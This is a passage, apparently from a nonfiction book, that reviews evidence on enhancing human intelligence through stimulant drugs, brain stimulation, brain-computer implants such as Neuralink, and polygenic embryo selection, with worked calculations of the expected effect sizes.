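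After a cell releases these chemicals, proteins called transporters collect them for reuse. Methylphenidate blocks the transporters, so the chemicals stay active for longer. Dextroamphetamine does the same and also makes cells release more dopamine. Modafinil has a weaker effect on the dopamine transporter. According to *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, it also seems to indirectly stimulate the orexin system, a group of brain cells that keeps people awake.

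None of this clearly improves reasoning. A stimulant may help a sleepy student solve an algebra problem by restoring her concentration. If she is wide awake but has no idea how to solve it, the drug may only keep her at her desk longer.

Brain scans give some support to this distinction. In *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks*, Kay, Wheelock and colleagues (2025) compared scans of 5,795 children aged 8 to 11, of whom 337 had taken a stimulant that morning. The children who had taken a stimulant differed from the others in brain networks involved in wakefulness and reward, but not in the networks that direct attention. Five healthy adults who took methylphenidate showed the same main changes. The pattern resembled the effect of a longer night's sleep.

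The children's school grades and test scores were consistent with this. Children with ADHD did better if they took a stimulant, and short sleepers who took one got better grades. Well-rested children without ADHD who took one reacted faster but scored no higher. Kay and colleagues suggest that stimulants make dull tasks, such as maths homework, feel more worthwhile. However, the children were not assigned to the drugs at random. *Methamphetamine modulates functional connectivity signatures of sustained attention and arousal* also reports that a related drug did alter connections linked to sustained attention. The scans therefore leave some doubt about whether stimulants act on attention, but they show no sign of a direct effect on reasoning.

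### The size of the effect

*How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined 47 studies in which healthy, rested adults took mental tests after a dose of one of the three drugs or a placebo. It gives the effects in standard deviations, which can be multiplied by 15 for a rough equivalent in IQ points.

| Drug | Studies | Average effect (standard deviations) | In IQ-like points | 95% range in points |
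|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 | 1.8 | 0.3 to 3.2 |
| Methylphenidate | 24 | 0.21 | 3.2 | 1.4 to 4.8 |
| Dextroamphetamine | 10 | 0.21 | 3.2 | −0.9 to 7.1 |

Methylphenidate would move an average person up about eight places from the middle of a group of 100. Roberts and colleagues conclude that dextroamphetamine does not work, but "unproven" would be more accurate, because their estimate of its effect is the same as for methylphenidate and much less certain.

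The conversion to IQ points is generous, because none of the test categories was reasoning. Methylphenidate helped most with recalling information (0.43) and staying attentive (0.42), and less with holding back a wrong response (0.27). Modafinil improved only "updating" (0.28), or replacing old information in working memory with new, as when someone keeps track of the last three numbers in a long list. The true averages may also be lower, because another 22 papers lacked usable data and many of them had found no effect.

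Bostrom and Sandberg thought a lasting three-point gain in general ability would be worth having, but a dose of methylphenidate wears off the same day.

Small gains on laboratory tests may not carry over to real work. Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025), in *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*, gave 75 students 35 minutes to study four short texts and examined them the next day. Students who took methylphenidate before studying averaged 6.6 out of 10, those who took it before the exam averaged 7.0, and those who took only placebos averaged 6.4. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

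The title of that paper overstates its findings. Students who took the drug before the exam scored about a third of a standard deviation higher than the placebo group, a larger difference than the average effect Roberts and colleagues found. The trial had about 25 people in each group, so it could rule out only a very large benefit.

### The knapsack experiment

Most laboratory tests are simpler than the problems people face at work. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) used a harder test, in which people choose items to pack in a knapsack. Each item has a weight and a value, and the aim is to pack the most valuable load within a weight limit.

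Starting with the item worth most per kilogram does not always give the highest total value. Suppose the limit is 10 kg, and the choice is between a 6 kg item worth £72 and two 5 kg items worth £50 each. The 6 kg item is worth the most per kilogram, at £12, but it leaves no room for either of the others, which are worth £100 together. Twelve items have 4,096 possible combinations, far too many to check by hand in four minutes, so people need a systematic approach. Planning a delivery route or dividing a budget between projects is difficult for similar reasons.

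Forty healthy volunteers aged 18 to 35 visited the laboratory four times, at least a week apart. On each visit they swallowed an identical-looking capsule containing 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of dextroamphetamine, 200 mg of modafinil or a placebo. Neither they nor the experimenters knew which it contained. Ninety minutes later, they tried eight knapsack puzzles, twice each, on a laptop.

The drugs made people try harder. People spent about 29 seconds longer on each puzzle on methylphenidate and about 19 seconds longer on dextroamphetamine. They also moved six or seven more items in and out of the knapsack. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest puzzles as they had spent on the hardest ones after a placebo. The increases on modafinil were smaller and could have been due to chance.

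The extra effort did not help. People found the best answer about half the time, with or without the drugs, with no significant difference between the two. The average value of their knapsacks fell slightly on the drugs. Bowman and colleagues measured the quality of effort by the value gained per move, which fell on all three drugs. The first full knapsack people packed also had fewer items in common with the best one, which suggests they were choosing less systematically.

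People whose moves were more productive than average on the placebo tended to be below average on each of the drugs, while weaker performers tended to be above average. Chance alone usually brings extreme scores closer to the average on a second test, but it would not push good performers below it. Even so, the individual results may not be reliable, because people who did relatively well on methylphenidate tended to do relatively badly on dextroamphetamine, even though the two drugs act in very similar ways.

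The volunteers had never taken drugs of this kind, and they took single doses at the high end of what doctors prescribe. Regular users on a lower dose might do better. Some work also rewards persistence more than strategy. A drug that makes a lawyer keep going might help her check a 300-page contract for errors, but it might also lead her to spend hours on a bad idea when she is deciding how to argue a difficult case.

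### Why the starting level matters

Many researchers explain such reversals by an inverted U, in which too little dopamine or noradrenaline in the front of the brain impairs thinking, and so does too much. Suppose, for illustration, that performance is 100 − (*x* − 10)², where *x* is the level of dopamine and 10 is the best level. A drug that adds 3 units takes one person from 7 to 10 and raises her score from 91 to 100. It takes another person from 10 to 13 and lowers his score from 100 to 91. A trial of just these two people would find no average effect, although the drug changed both their scores.

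Experimental evidence supports part of this account. *The effect of fampridine on working memory* cites earlier research in which dextroamphetamine helped healthy adults with poor working memory and impaired those with good working memory. The paper itself tested fampridine and found no overall benefit.

Geurts, den Ouden and colleagues (2026), in *Methylphenidate enhances or impairs the cognitive control of Pavlovian bias*, found a similar split in 100 healthy adults. The participants learned which pictured mushrooms to collect and which to throw away, and separately learned to associate certain patterns with winning or losing money. The experimenters then showed the mushrooms against those patterns. People were more likely to collect a mushroom when it appeared against a pattern they associated with winning, even though the patterns were irrelevant.

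Methylphenidate had no average effect on this bias. Among the third of people with the lowest working-memory capacity, the bias was clear on the placebo and not detectable on the drug. The reverse was true among the top third. An earlier study had found a similar result in the same volunteers, so this is not an independent replication.

Scientists are less sure of the explanation. They often use working-memory capacity as a rough measure of a person's dopamine level because early brain scans linked the two, but *Neuropharmacology of language* notes that a later study of 100 people did not find the link.

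If the pattern holds, these drugs would tend to narrow differences in ability. They might help a struggling student pass but make a top mathematician slightly worse, so they would be unlikely to produce Vinge's sinister elite. An optimum near the normal level would also fit the evolutionary reasons for doubting that simple changes can improve the brain.

### Orexin and klotho

Newer drugs act on the orexin system directly. People with the main form of narcolepsy have lost most of the cells that make orexin, and Takeda's drug oveporexton imitates the missing signal. In trials it made patients much better at staying awake. This promotes wakefulness more precisely than raising dopamine across the brain, and it could be useful to night-shift nurses or pilots. But well-rested people already produce orexin, and a stronger signal to stay awake would not necessarily help them reason.

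Klotho, a protein that circulates in the blood and declines with age, is a more interesting candidate because it does not seem to be mainly a stimulant. In 2023 the neuroscientist Dena Dubal and her colleagues reported that a single low-dose injection improved memory in elderly rhesus monkeys for at least two weeks, though higher doses did not. However, the injection may have restored something the monkeys had lost with age, in which case it might do little for a healthy 25-year-old.

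### Stimulation from outside the skull

Researchers can also try to influence the brain with electricity, magnetism or sound, without surgery. The simplest method passes a steady current between electrodes on the scalp. The current is too weak to make brain cells fire by itself, but it can make them slightly more or less likely to fire. Another version uses a current that varies rapidly and randomly. In magnetic stimulation, a coil held near the head produces brief magnetic pulses, which create electric currents in the brain that can be strong enough to make cells fire. Ultrasonic stimulation focuses low-intensity sound waves through the skull and can reach deeper areas.

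*Cognitive enhancement by brain stimulation techniques* (Ebrahimzadeh and Soltanian-Zadeh, 2026) reports that, until recently, doctors used brain stimulation mainly to help patients recover lost abilities. Electrical stimulation has been the most popular method for improving learning in healthy people, partly because the equipment is cheap and portable.

Early results caused some excitement. In *Modulating Neuronal Activity Produces Specific and Long-Lasting Changes in Numerical Competence* (2010), Cohen Kadosh, Soskic and colleagues taught people invented number symbols over six days while passing a current through the parietal lobes, near the top and back of the brain. Current in one direction improved learning, and reversing it impaired learning.

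Roi Cohen Kadosh's group has since run a larger study with the randomly varying current. Zacharopoulos, Dehghani and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectivity and GABAergic signaling modulate the enhancement effect of neurostimulation*, divided 72 young adults into three groups of 24. One group received stimulation over the front of the brain, another over the parietal lobes, and the third wore the electrodes but received a sham treatment. For five days the participants practised two kinds of arithmetic problem, solving some by applying an unfamiliar rule and memorising the answers to others.

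People initially took roughly three seconds to calculate a correct answer, and frontal stimulation cut this by about half a second. It did not reliably help with memorised answers, and parietal stimulation had no clear effect on either. Frontal stimulation mainly helped people whose earlier brain scans had shown weak links between frontal and parietal areas, and who would otherwise have been expected to learn poorly. As with the drugs, the benefit seemed to depend on a person's starting level.

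The stimulation may not have improved learning. The gap between the groups tended to narrow over the five days, so the stimulated group may have been quicker from the start. An earlier study using the same task found that stimulation also helped with memorised answers, but this study did not confirm that. Zacharopoulos and colleagues also expected stimulation to change the levels of two brain chemicals, but it did not do so reliably. They found no evidence that it improved working memory, and suggest that people may have paid closer attention.

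Other trials had similar results. *Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combined 23 trials that compared training under a steady current with training under a sham one. Stimulation improved working-memory performance by 0.19 standard deviations, equivalent to about three points on an IQ-style scale. The gain was clear on tasks people had practised, but on working-memory tasks they had not practised it was smaller and could have been chance. Wang and colleagues could not show that the two gains differed, so some benefit may carry over to unpractised tasks, but those tasks also tested memory rather than general reasoning.

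Stimulating the vagus nerve in the outer ear has given larger effects. The nerve carries signals to the brainstem, so the current does not have to pass through the skull. *Sorting the mind* (Liu and Li, 2026) combined 30 studies and found an average gain of 0.41 standard deviations across all mental tests, which would be about six IQ-like points. The gain for working memory and attention was only 0.19 standard deviations. The studies averaged about 50 people each, and small studies can exaggerate an effect, so larger trials could well find a smaller one.

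### What would show a real gain

So far, drugs and brain stimulation seem to improve wakefulness, attention, some kinds of memory and performance on practised tasks. None of the trials shows a rise in general intelligence, but few of them tested for one, and a modest gain could have gone unnoticed.

A better trial would give people ten or more different tests, including reasoning problems they had never practised, and check whether scores rose across the whole set, as Ritchie and colleagues did for schooling. A drug that raised only memory scores would not count as raising intelligence.

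The trial would also have to be much larger than most of those above. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of three IQ points, with the usual 5% limit on false positives, each group would need about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (15/3)² people, or 392. If the researchers also tested everyone beforehand and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.8, about 140 in each group would be enough. Detecting a gain of 15 points would take only 16 people in each group, even without the earlier test, so an ordinary trial that measured general ability would probably detect a gain that large.

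Participants in a trial should be well rested, or the drug might only be making up for lost sleep. One group should take caffeine instead of an inactive pill. Stimulants raise the heart rate, so people can often guess they have taken one, and may try harder as a result. Using caffeine would make guessing harder and show whether the drug did anything for reasoning that caffeine could not. The trial should last for months, because people may become used to a drug, and it should measure real work, such as marks on a university course.

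If a drug did pass this test, it could spread far faster than any change made before birth. Bowman's volunteers waited only 90 minutes for their capsules to take effect. Adults of any age could take the pill and switch to a better one later, so it would not cause Sparrow's rat race. But institutions would have little time to respond. If an effective pill went on sale in January, examination boards would have to decide what to do about it before the summer.

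## Whether brain implants can extend thinking

Stimulants, and currents applied from outside the skull, affect large areas of the brain at once. Electrodes inside the brain can record from single cells or stimulate small groups of them, so an implant could in principle do something more specific than keep a person alert. So far, surgeons have mostly given these implants to people who cannot move or speak.

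### From brain cells to a cursor

Noland Arbaugh lost the use of his arms and legs in a lake accident in 2016. In January 2024 he became the first person to receive an implant from Neuralink, a company founded by Elon Musk. In *The Merge*, Vance describes how a surgeon removed a circle of bone from Arbaugh's skull and a robot sewed very fine threads into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. The threads carry electrodes, and a device the size of a coin sends their signals wirelessly to a computer.

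When a brain cell fires, it produces a brief electrical pulse called a spike. A nearby electrode picks up the spikes, and the system counts them in each fraction of a second. Arbaugh cannot move his hand, but cells in his motor cortex still fire when he tries to, and which cells fire faster depends on the direction he is trying to move it.

Software called a decoder then has to learn which pattern of spikes goes with which movement. The user watches a target on a screen and imagines moving towards it, so the software can match each pattern to the intended movement. Suppose one cell fires faster when the user tries to move right, and another when the user tries to move left. A simple decoder might subtract the second cell's firing rate from the first's and move the cursor right at 10 pixels a second for each spike per second of difference. If the first cell fires 40 times a second and the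 second 10 times, the cursor moves right at 300 pixels a second. Real decoders combine signals from many cells and can recognise several kinds of movement. *Neuralink trial participant ditches mouth stick to play GTA 6* (Morales, 2026) describes a man who plays a video game by imagining that he is tapping his ring finger or sliding his hand.

For speech, surgeons put the electrodes in areas that control the lips, tongue and jaw. The user tries to talk, the decoder estimates which sounds were intended, and a language model picks words that fit. If the sounds could be either "ice cream" or "I scream", the model can usually use the rest of the sentence to pick the right one.

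The signals change from day to day, partly because electrodes shift. Most of Arbaugh's threads pulled back within weeks, and engineers had to rewrite the software to restore his control. Antipov (2026), in *Рекорд мозга*, reports that Neuralink has since trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of recordings to find stable patterns. Some decoders now last for weeks instead of days, and some users recalibrate for ten minutes a week instead of ten minutes a day.

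### Lost abilities and new ones

In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed Neuralink to start its first pivotal trial, a late-stage study that could support a request to sell the device. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company had worked with more than 30 participants by then. The trial is for people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. The implant gives them another way to use a computer, but does not cure them or restore movement. Neuralink took almost three years to reach about 30 people, so even a very good implant would probably spread more slowly than a pill.

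Some of Neuralink's rivals are trying other methods. Synchron avoids opening the skull; its surgeons make a cut at the base of the neck and guide the device to the brain through a blood vessel, according to Fortune (2023). Sacra, a company-research firm, counts ten Synchron patients. Paradromics, like Neuralink, puts electrodes into brain tissue. Merge Labs, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, hopes to use ultrasound and specially designed molecules instead.

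Engineers measure cursor control in bits per second, which reflects both speed and accuracy. If a screen shows 1,024 squares and the user picks the right one every second, the rate is 10 bits per second, because ten yes-or-no questions can single out one square in 1,024. One Neuralink participant has reached 11.32 bits per second, which the company says is better than most able-bodied people.

Decoded speech is still slower than ordinary talk. 江流川 (2026) compares the main results in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*. In 2023 a Stanford team decoded 62 words a minute from a patient with ALS and got 23.8% of the words wrong, and a team at the University of California, San Francisco, reached 78 words a minute with a severely paralysed woman. Neuralink reported 75 words a minute in October 2026, from one patient in the first week of use, with 5.8% of the words wrong.

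A patient at the University of California, Davis, has probably gained the most from an implant in daily life. Over 19 months, he used it at home for more than 3,800 hours and produced more than 180,000 sentences. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, reports that the patient can work full time.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, collected figures for healthy people that allow a rough comparison.

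| Task | With an implant | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets on a screen | 11.32 bits a second | 10 to 12 bits a second at best, in laboratory movement tasks |
| Speaking | 78 words a minute | 160 words a minute when giving a talk |
| Writing | 90 characters a minute, from imagined handwriting | 600 characters a minute for an advanced typist |

In the speech and writing studies, implants restored part of a lost ability. Only the cursor record might exceed what a typical healthy person can do, and it is within the range of the best performances without an implant. Laboratories also use different tasks and scoring methods, so small differences between their results may not mean much. Even a clearly better cursor score would show only that someone with an implant could select squares faster than a person using a mouse, not that they could think better.

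### Ten bits a second

Musk wants implants to do more than help patients. He has said that people have "a bandwidth problem" because communicating with computers through their fingers is too slow. Zheng and Meister think he is wrong about where the bottleneck is.

They estimate that an advanced typist conveys about 10 bits of information a second. Such a typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. Each character carries only about one bit because readers of English can often guess the next letter.

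Slow fingers could explain that figure, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate perceiving from moving. In one contest, people study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so identifying one means taking in 65 bits. A record holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second, before making any moves. By comparison, the light-sensitive cells for colour vision in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second. The brain discards nearly all of this and uses only what it needs to choose the next action.

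If thinking is the slow part, a faster output channel adds little. Suppose a novelist spends five hours a day deciding what to write and one hour typing it. An implant that made typing instant would let her do six hours' work in five, a gain of 20%, and she could get some of that gain now by dictating. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer through an implant at about 10 bits a second, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead.

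"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" uses the name "the Musk illusion" for the belief that people have far more to express than they manage to express. A person could think any of about a thousand different things in the next second, so it feels as though all of them are already in mind. But even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time.

The figure of 10 bits a second is approximate. Zheng and Meister's table ranges from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to as many as 50 for recognising objects, and one estimate for speech is 39. That leaves room for an implant to double or triple some people's output, but not to multiply it by a thousand. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out a bigger gap in the evidence. All the measurements come from people acting through ordinary bodies, so people might have a faster inner stream of plans or ideas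 that the measurements don't capture. Jiang doubts that this stream would be vastly faster, because brains evolved to control bodies that move at a certain pace.

In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle, the head of Paradromics, largely accepts the low figure for the speed of thought but still wants implants that carry much more data. He compares them to a speed camera. A number plate contains only a few characters, but a camera with eight pixels could not read it. Similarly, a decoder may need detailed recordings to work out a simple choice. He also imagines a game in which a player throws a basketball into one hoop on seeing a cat and the other on seeing a dog. Each decision conveys one bit, but a paralysed player who merely told a robot "left" would miss the fun of throwing. This is a good reason to build better implants for people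 who have lost movement or sight, but it doesn't apply to healthy people, who can already throw the ball.

The bandwidth argument is also limited, because bits per second measure how fast people make choices, not how good those choices are. A mathematician typing a proof and a clerk copying an invoice may both produce 10 bits a second. An implant could therefore make someone more intelligent without making them faster, but it would have to change how they think.

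### Sending information in

An implant that put knowledge into the brain could be much more useful than one that sped up typing. Zheng and Meister estimate that someone who memorised things day and night for 100 years would take in less than four gigabytes. A medical student who could load a textbook in an afternoon would save months.

Sending even simple sensations to the brain has proved difficult. Cochlear implants let many deaf people follow speech, but Zheng and Meister report that after decades of work on retinal implants, every patient who had one was still legally blind. In 2025 a newer type let some patients read letters again.

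Skills would be harder to implant. Jiang gives the example of a pianist, whose ability depends on the size of her hands, the strength of her fingers and thousands of hours of correcting mistakes. Her brain activity would not work for someone with different hands, though stimulation might still help a learner practise more efficiently. Jiang leaves open whether facts and concepts could be implanted directly, but Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), saw a similar obstacle to doing so. Computers can exchange files because they share formats, whereas each brain develops its own way of representing ideas.

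Another proposal is to link brains to each other, so that colleagues could share an idea without putting it into words. *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus* describes an early experiment. Rats had to remember which of two levers they had pressed and, after a delay of up to 30 seconds, press the other one. The researchers recorded brain activity from trained rats and used it to stimulate others that had never practised with a delay, and this improved the second group's performance. But remembering one of two levers takes only one bit of information. Two linked people would still have to decide what to send and make sense of what arrived, so the link would not remove the limit on thinking.

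A more modest hope is for an external memory that works like a person's own. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of someone's mind if they always have it with them and trust it as other people trust their memories. By that standard, many people's phones may already be part of their minds. Natural memory still has the advantage that it often works without a deliberate search. A doctor who knows about a rare disease may recognise it as soon as a patient describes the symptoms, while a doctor who relies on a database first has to think of searching it. An implant could supply the fact unprompted, but so could software that listened to the consultation and displayed a message.

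Bostrom made the same point about implants in general. Surgery carries risks such as infection and bleeding, and a healthy person can get most of the benefits from a screen. By his figures, the retina already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits a second, and the visual cortex interprets them very well. Sending in more data would not help unless the rest of the brain could use it. This objection is strong against implants that only carry information, but weaker against implants that improve the brain's own processing.

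### A memory prosthesis

Robert Hampson, Dong Song and their colleagues have come closest to building an implant of the second kind. Their device works on the hippocampus, a part of the brain people need to form new memories. Signals there pass from a region called CA3 to one called CA1. The researchers record both regions during a memory task and build a mathematical model that predicts CA1's spikes from CA3's. They use the patient's successful trials to find the pattern that goes with remembering, then stimulate CA1 with that pattern while the patient looks at something new.

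Early versions repaired damage in rats. *Memory Prosthesis* describes a test on rats after researchers had used chemicals to damage the connection between the two regions. The rats succeeded on the two-lever task less than 50% of the time without the device, which is no better than guessing, and more than 90% of the time with it.

In 2018 the team reported results from eight people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains so that doctors could locate the source of their seizures. The patients saw a picture and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several others. Stimulation improved their short-term memory by about 37% over their own baseline. With a gain of that size, a patient who normally recognised 50 pictures out of 100 would recognise 68 or 69. *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* reports that patterns from the model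 worked significantly better than random stimulation of the same strength and frequency, which suggests that the pattern matters and not just the current.

A later version had less consistent effects. *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (2024) tested fixed patterns of stimulation, each meant to help a patient remember one category of picture. Memory changed significantly in 22.4% of the combinations of patient and category, improving in about 15% and getting worse in about 7%. At the usual 5% significance threshold, chance alone would produce about 2.5% in each direction, so the stimulation probably both helped and harmed memory. Nearly all the improvement was in patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain.

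That last result is the main reason not to expect the same gains in healthy people. Stimulants also seem to help weaker performers most. *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* reports that the team's model can "restore and even enhance" memory processing in animals and people, so a gain in healthy brains is possible. But the device learns from a person's own successes, and may only make them more frequent. That would be very useful to someone revising for an exam, but would not obviously help with a problem they had never been able to solve. Recognising pictures is also only a small part of intelligence. A trial in healthy volunteers could settle the matter, but few surgeons would perform brain surgery on a healthy person for research.

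### Merging with AI

Musk argues for implants because he expects AI to become far more capable than people and worries that people will have no influence over it. This argument does not require implants to be better than a screen today. He says he founded Neuralink to build a fast connection "such that we can be symbiotic with AI". If people could think together with the machines, they would share the machines' abilities and keep a say in what happened. Vance notes that people in Silicon Valley call this the Merge.

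The bandwidth argument is a problem for this plan. If an AI system made choices at 1,000 bits a second and its human partner at 10, the human would supply about one bit in a hundred. A faster connection would not change that unless the person could also think faster. The combination might be extremely intelligent, but almost all of the intelligence would be in the machine.

Musk could reply that control does not require much data, since a chief executive can direct thousands of employees with a few sentences a day. But she can do this only if she understands their reports well enough to notice when something has gone wrong. People working with a far more intelligent machine would need the same kind of understanding, and a faster connection would not provide it.

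An implant could save time by acting on what the user was about to choose. Jiang warns that a brain prepares many words and actions that the person then rejects. Someone might mentally compose a furious reply to their manager, then decide not to send it. If the AI sent the reply as soon as it detected the words, the user would lose control of their email. Asking for confirmation first would prevent this, but the AI would again have to wait for the person to decide.

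People who merged early would also soon face the obsolescence that Sparrow describes if surgeons could not safely replace their implants. Vance remarks that the first Neuralink implant was by definition the worst the company would ever make.

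## How much choosing among embryos can add

In embryo selection, parents create several embryos by IVF and implant the one with the preferred genetic prediction, so no one has to operate on a healthy brain. Companies already sell predictions of intelligence for this purpose. The likely gain is easier to calculate than that from a drug or an implant, because it depends on a few quantities that researchers can measure now.

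### How geneticists build a score

A genome-wide association study of intelligence compares the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their results on a reasoning test. People commonly differ at several million positions in their DNA, and at each one a person carries zero, one or two copies of a particular letter. The researchers check each position separately to see whether people with more copies score slightly higher or lower on average.

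Almost every difference they find is tiny. To get a useful prediction, they add the effects together:

*S* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + …

Here *x* is the number of copies a person carries at each position and *w* is the estimated effect of one copy. Suppose each copy of one letter is associated with 0.1 more IQ points and each copy of another with 0.05 fewer. An embryo with two copies of the first and one of the second gets 0.2 − 0.05, or 0.15 points, from those two letters. The full polygenic score may include millions of terms. Neighbouring letters tend to pass from parent to child together, so statisticians shrink the weights to avoid counting the same cause several times. The geneticist Sasha Gusev writes in *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil* that the method is mostly ordinary regressions, with very little AI.

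Nobody understands well how intelligence works, but a clinic can rank embryos without knowing what any of the relevant genetic variants do in the brain.

Geneticists judge a score by how much of the variance in IQ it predicts. The main published score for intelligence came from a study of about 270,000 people and predicts about 5%, according to *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult polygenic g scores*. By combining several scores, researchers have predicted 11% of the variance in some mental abilities, as Lin, Procopio and colleagues report in *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities*.

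### From eggs to a ranking

The woman takes hormones so that several eggs ripen at once. A doctor collects them with a needle, and an embryologist fertilises them and lets them grow for five or six days. The embryologist then removes a few cells from each embryo's outer layer, which would later form the placenta, and freezes the embryos while a laboratory reads the DNA. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* reports that reading DNA from across an embryo's whole genome has only recently become affordable. Before that, clinics could test for single-gene disorders and for missing or extra chromosomes.

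Software calculates a score for each embryo, and the parents usually start with the highest-scoring one. If it fails to implant, they try the next. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* says a couple may get as many as ten embryos. Doctors used to pick whichever embryo looked healthiest, which was probably close to a random choice with respect to intelligence.

### The expected gain

Suppose a couple has ten embryos. The expected gain over picking one at random is

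Gain = 1.54 × 15 × √*V* × 0.71

where *V* is the share of the variance in IQ that the score predicts. The first number comes from the bell curve: the highest of ten random draws is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying by 15 turns standard deviations into IQ points.

The square root of *V* is the correlation between the score and IQ. If *V* is 10%, the correlation is about 0.32, so people who are one standard deviation above the mean on the score average about 0.32 standard deviations above the mean in IQ. The rest of the variation in IQ comes from environment, chance and genetic effects that the score misses.

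The last number accounts for the embryos being siblings. Each parent passes on a random half of their DNA, and the scores of one couple's children have about half the variance of strangers' scores. Their standard deviation is therefore about √½, or 0.71, times that of strangers.

The gain is about 3.7 points if the score predicts 5% of the variance, 5.2 if it predicts 10% and 9.4 if it predicts 33%. The table gives the gain for other numbers of embryos.

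| Embryos | *V* = 5% | *V* = 10% | *V* = 19% | *V* = 33% | *V* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 7.1 | 9.4 | 11.5 |
| 20 | 4.4 | 6.3 | 8.6 | 11.4 | 14.0 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 11.6 | 15.3 | 18.8 |

Extra embryos soon stop helping much. In the 19% column, going from two embryos to ten adds 4.5 points, but ten more add only 1.5. The eleventh embryo has a one in 11 chance of beating the first ten, and the hundred-and-first has a one in 101 chance of beating the first hundred. The margin by which a new best embryo wins also tends to shrink. Improving the score has diminishing returns too, because the gain from a given number of embryos grows with the square root of the variance the score predicts, so doubling the gain requires a score that predicts four times as much.

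### Three forecasts

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom assumed that the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The formula gives the same figure for a score that predicts half the variance, so their estimates match the last column of the table: 4.2 points for the best of two embryos, 11.5 for the best of ten and 18.8 for the best of a hundred. They concluded that selection alone might have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over the next fifty years. They expected much larger changes if scientists learned to make eggs and sperm from stem cells.

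The pseudonymous writer Gwern made a lower estimate in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, using data from 2016 and 2017. Common genetic variants seemed to account for at least 33% of the variance in test scores, which limits the gain from choosing the best of ten embryos to about 9 IQ points. The best polygenic score available in 2016 would have added about 3 points.

Karavani and colleagues (2019), in *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*, put the gain at about 2.5 IQ points, or 2.5 centimetres if parents chose for height. Their forecast hardly differs from Shulman and Bostrom's in its mathematics, but it estimates what parents could get in 2019 rather than what a nearly complete polygenic score could do.

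Karavani and colleagues also stressed how uncertain the result would be for any one family. They looked at 28 large families with grown children, some with as many as 20, according to Medical Xpress' *Simulations suggest embryo selection based on traits like height or IQ* (2019). In most of the families, the child with the highest genetic score for height was not the tallest.

Intelligence would be at least as hard to predict for one child. If a score predicts 19% of the variance in IQ and full siblings' IQs correlate at 0.5, the child from the highest-scoring of ten embryos would be expected to have an IQ 7 points above the average for the couple's children. But the 95% range would run from about 12 points below that average to 27 above, and nearly a quarter of the children chosen this way would fall below it.

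In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, Gusev calculates that choosing among ten embryos would add about 6 IQ points. He compares this with the 8 points by which one person's score can differ between two sittings of an IQ test. The comparison is a useful warning to parents who expect to notice the difference in their own child. It matters less for society, because chance variation in scores averages out over a large group and a real gain of 6 points would not.

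### Testing scores on grown siblings

The first baby chosen by polygenic score was born in 2020, according to Gwern, and announced in 2021, according to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, so the oldest such children are only about six. Researchers therefore use grown siblings as stand-ins for embryos and check whether the sibling with the higher score also did better on an intelligence test. Each sibling inherits a random mixture of the same parents' DNA, which King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* calls the "Mendelian lottery", so differences between their scores do not reflect how rich or educated their parents were.

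Herasight, which sells embryo screening, ran this test on 4,642 pairs of siblings from UK Biobank, a database of about half a million British volunteers. It had kept the siblings out of the data used to build the score. The score's correlation with results on a short reasoning test was 0.41 among people in general and 0.36 between siblings, or 88% as strong. A smaller test on 736 pairs of American children aged 9 and 10 gave similar results.

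The company then corrected for noise in the British test, which has only 13 questions and often gives different results when people take it twice. If much of the variation in results is noise, a genetic score can predict real ability better than it predicts test results. The correction raises the correlation between siblings from 0.36 to 0.46, and the expected gain from ten embryos from 5.8 points to 7.4. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports that the company claims a gain of 6 to 9 points.

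The correction is reasonable, since parents care about ability, not scores on a 13-question test. But it assumes that everything the short test misses is noise or the same general ability. If the test partly measures a narrow skill with numbers and words, the true gain in general ability would be smaller. Herasight got similar results with a different method that combined several tests, so any error from this assumption is probably not large.

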